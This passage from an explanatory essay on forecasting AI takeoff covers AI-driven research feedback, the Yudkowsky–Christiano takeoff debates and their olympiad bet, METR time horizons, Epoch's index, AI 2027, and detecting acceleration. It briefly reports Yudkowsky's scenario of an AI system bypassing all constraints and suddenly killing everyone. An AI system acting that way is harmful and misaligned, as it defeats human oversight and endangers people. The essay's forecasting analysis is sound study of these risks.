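An uneven workforce of this kind could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they made that one a million times as efficient, training as a whole would be less than twice as efficient. While the spurt lasted, it would look like the start of an explosion. Acceleration could also stay confined to tasks with answers that a program can check, such as optimising code. AI research would then speed up while AI systems got little better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system could still discover something that makes it broad, such as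 a way to learn from far fewer examples.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff can see unreleased systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are more useful for learning what arguments researchers make than for estimating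 how many hold each view.

Other forecasts show a similar spread. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the METR study, because a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

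### When an acceleration would show

If r can't be measured well in advance, a forecaster might watch for the acceleration itself. Li and colleagues worked out how long it would take to detect. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random moments, and the average wait gets shorter as software improves. The threshold is still r = 1, but the model gives a range of dates for the singularity instead of a single date.

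The model uses Chan's values for λ and β and starts from a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. Its smooth version reaches infinity after almost 17 months. An observer records when each improvement arrives and must decide whether the pace is constant or rising, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed to decide | Average time to decide | Average time left |
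|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast, since a fixed delay in deploying improvements, like the generation times Ord describes, removes the singularity altogether. They also assume an observer who knows the starting pace and exactly how steep the acceleration would be, and who sees every improvement as it happens, whereas someone outside the company sees only model releases and benchmark scores. The data provide useful warning only if progress comes in many small steps, because with a few large steps the curve does not visibly bend until the process is nearly over.

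## Trend lines of AI capability

Research returns are hard to measure, but anyone can plot what AI systems can do and extend the line. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how far to trust such lines. Christiano had largely taken over Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, though according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

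### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing by nearly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The essay therefore predicts an intermediate stage of growth that lasts long enough for people to notice and react.

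Christiano expected it to, because people would build a slightly worse system before an extremely powerful one. The worse system would already be valuable, so companies would use it. He also thought nearly all important technologies had developed this way, including computers, aeroplanes and solar panels.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until an AI system suddenly killed everyone. He agreed that world output follows a smooth curve, but said this was because it combines a vast number of products, each with its own bottlenecks and regulators. He thought a sufficiently powerful AI system could bypass all these constraints, and that regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after such a system arrived.

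Yudkowsky also argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas would have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it produced hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have developed almost no technology. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will select AI systems for usefulness at every step. That weakens the analogy, but Yudkowsky could still say that a small change in design once produced a huge change in ability.

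### Choosing a trend

In a later chat with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, Yudkowsky objected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry and a metric that give one. Their test case was the board game Go, in which programs had gained about one "stone" of playing strength a year since 1980. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's programs of 2016 and 2017 were about five years ahead of that trend.

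Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones as the unit in hindsight to make the jump look small. Christiano replied that the chart dated from 2014, before the jump, and that he was using "stone" for a fixed difference in Elo, the usual measure of playing strength, which is calculated from game results. But his estimate changed when he did the calculation in Elo points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate such gaps, he settled on about ten years ahead.

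The trend was real and he hadn't chosen it in hindsight, yet it missed by a decade. Christiano explained that few people had worked on Go before DeepMind, and that jumps become rarer as a technology attracts investment. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the process behind the curve, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how much effort a field has attracted as well as what its chart looks like.

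Christiano also proposed a chart for the intelligence explosion itself. It would plot how long the AI systems of each year would take to improve themselves explosively, and he guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, a system that needs two hours would arrive 13 years after one that needs two years, so somebody would have used the slower system long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system must come first, but not that it must come more than two years earlier. The chart has no data because nobody has a way to measure how long a system would take.

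### A gold medal in mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a prediction that would separate their views before any takeoff, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that a system would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

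Christiano suggested how much observers should update on the result. Yudkowsky had given an AI system winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so if one won, someone who had trusted both equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's should rise by only a tenth, because they had given that outcome probabilities of 0.92 and 0.84 respectively. Christiano later added that observers could reasonably update less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

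On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said the model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). It solved five of the six problems by OpenAI's own marking. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, marked by the olympiad's coordinators. Yudkowsky had therefore given more accurate odds on the medal than Christiano. Neither system solved the sixth problem, so the event to which Christiano had given 4 per cent didn't happen.

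This shows that Christiano underestimated the speed of AI progress in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth. A steeper smooth trend would also have reached gold by 2025, and Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024. Extrapolating from that result would have given a better forecast than either man made in 2021. Yudkowsky also thought a gold medal unlikely, and his 16 per cent estimate didn't come from a model of self-improvement.

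A bet on their main disagreement was harder to arrange. Christiano offered odds of more than 25 per cent that growth would exceed 10 per cent for four consecutive years before 2045. But he recognised that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

The side predictions that Yudkowsky and Hanson made in their 2008 debate have a similar problem, because they don't test the main disagreement, which was about what happens once AI systems do the research. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn scored these predictions and judged that Hanson had probably done slightly better. 1a3orn also favoured Hanson's policy of reasoning with concepts that have predicted things before. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which Hanson expected to come first.

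### METR's time horizon

METR has produced the best-known trend line since then. Its chart shows the time horizon of each AI system, which is the length of task the system completes half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds of human work to many hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest. Then they ran each AI system on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

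P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is a half. If s is 1 and h is an hour, the system succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks, and it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. An employer who needs reliable work therefore learns little from the 50 per cent time horizon alone.

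The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, lying close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. The doubling time was 207 days in the 2025 paper. Estimates depend on the start date chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

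The table extends each line from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon was 320 minutes in the January figures. The table counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | September 2028 | September 2030 |
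| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of window moves the last date by almost three years. A long window has more data, but it includes years when developers built and trained models differently. A short window reflects current methods, but a forecaster who uses one may mistake a temporary spurt for a lasting change. To choose between them, the forecaster has to decide what caused the speed-up. If it came mainly from teaching models to reason at length before answering, for example, it could fade as the easy gains from that method run out.

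The next results were closer to the steeper lines. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though estimates this high have wide margins of error. For that date, the 89-day line gives 9.4 hours and the 207-day line gives 6.8 hours.

By spring METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In March it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent. In May it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. It also warned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR's chart therefore can't show whether horizons have followed the 89-day line since.

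### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Harder benchmarks can still separate models that have mastered the easy ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It gained 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21.

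Epoch's analysis, which used data up to December 2025, puts the change in April 2024. It found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after that date, about 90 per cent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year. The index's growth therefore sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

In the feedback calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index score, so a steady rise of 14 points a year means that efficiency doubles about three times a year. This is exponential growth at a new, higher rate. Hyperbolic growth in efficiency would make the line of index scores bend upwards, which hasn't happened so far.

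Over the same two years, AI companies reported that AI systems were doing much more of their coding. Either that help was still adding little to research as a whole, or harder problems were cancelling out its effect. The index can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI in a laboratory must soon produce a visible acceleration.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

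Some forecasts combine a trend line with a feedback model. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year.

The forecast behind the first date extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where AI systems can do all of a company's programming, and accounts for the help AI gives to research along the way. The forecast behind the second estimates how long human researchers would need for each further step, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work. It assumes a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman programmer and a 25-fold speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. A step that would take people four years would therefore take about ten months with the programmer and two months with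 the AI researcher.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the first part in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together fit into 45 months, however short the horizon was at the start. The table shows how long it takes to reach 2,000-hour tasks, before adding any help from AI.

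| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| One second | 103 months | 41 months |

Under the shrinking rule, systems that could manage only one-second tasks today would be ten months behind systems that could manage hour-long tasks. The current state of AI therefore has little influence on the forecast date. titotal objected that the data gave little support for this curve.

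Kokotajlo and Lifland based their case for shorter doubling times on an argument about skills rather than on the data. Going from one-week to two-week tasks may require new skills, but someone who can carry out a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If so, the doublings should get easier. This is a sensible argument for some shortening, but it doesn't establish how much or when it starts, and the 10 per cent figure matters a good deal.

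The team replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It relates effective compute to time horizons, and time horizons to how much coding AI systems can automate. Automated coding and the AI systems' improving judgement about which experiments to run then speed up research, which improves software and so raises effective compute again. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

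The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then cut its estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, after METR revised its measure and tested newer models. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means a system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The feedback part of the model had changed much less than the slope of METR's chart, so although this is a process model, its dates still depend on the choice of trend line.

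In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the 2025 predictions in their scenario *AI 2027* with what had happened. They found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole scenario ran at that slower pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027.

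That is a good record for such a specific scenario, but the graded year comes before the feedback is supposed to matter much, so it tests the trend line and hardly tests the speed-ups of 5 and 25. Self-grading also has limits. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts for judging its methods, and recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential takeoff models.

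### When infinity means 100 per cent

A curve can also accelerate because of the units it is plotted in. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose an AI system's failure rate on some kind of task falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Failure rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 |
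| 2 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4% | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 50 |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The middle and last columns describe the same progress, although the middle one forms a straight line and the last a hyperbola. The last column reaches infinity in year 5 only because the system has stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this infinity to the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

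METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system's horizon went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still be poor at learning on the job or from few examples, and another system might do much harder work with less compute. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't require infinite ability, so the shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027* are less strange than they look. For the same reason, the acceleration in METR's chart is weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, especially as Epoch's index rose at a steady rate for most of the same period.

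The choice of units can also hide acceleration. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord points out that a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date, so switching between them can't create or remove a singularity. But it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, which is what people usually look for in a chart.

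Ord's theorem implies that, even with the right units, data over a limited range can't determine what happens beyond it. Besides the size of the returns within that range, Ord would want to know whether they are rising or falling, and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

In the October 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, the ideal observer has to distinguish a steady pace of improvement from a pace that rises by a fixed percentage with each improvement.

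The difference between the two is tiny at first but grows quickly. Each new improvement widens the gap in rates, and the observer can also use all the earlier waiting times, so the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. An acceleration one-tenth as steep needs only about 4.6 times as many observations to detect.

This result depends on generous assumptions. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and the steepness, and knows that any acceleration began with the first improvement. The observer also decides only once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Checking again after each new improvement would raise the chance of a false alarm.

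Relaxing these assumptions makes detection harder. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. If the steepness is also unknown, no fixed number of observations can rule out every acceleration, because a slight one looks almost the same as none. METR's and Epoch's charts depart even further from these assumptions. They show occasional model releases, each combining many improvements, and nobody knows in advance when an acceleration would begin.

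Detecting the acceleration wouldn't give a precise date for its end either. If each improvement doubles capability, the time left has a 90 per cent chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. These multiples stay the same however close the singularity is. With the returns Chan and colleagues estimate, capability in a model that starts with 4.5-month doublings could reach infinity after about 10 to 32 months. If each improvement adds only 1 per cent, the range narrows to between 15.5 and 18 months, because many small random delays average out.

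These ranges treat the strength of the feedback as known. Li and colleagues also tried an illustrative spread of values based on a published estimate of r, which runs from about 0.7 to 2.1. This spread gives a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten years, because a value of r only just above 1 can delay it almost indefinitely.

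The preprint also calculates when people would have to act. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. If each improvement doubles capability, the government has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The model starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these assumptions the government would be too late before the observer had recorded any improvement.
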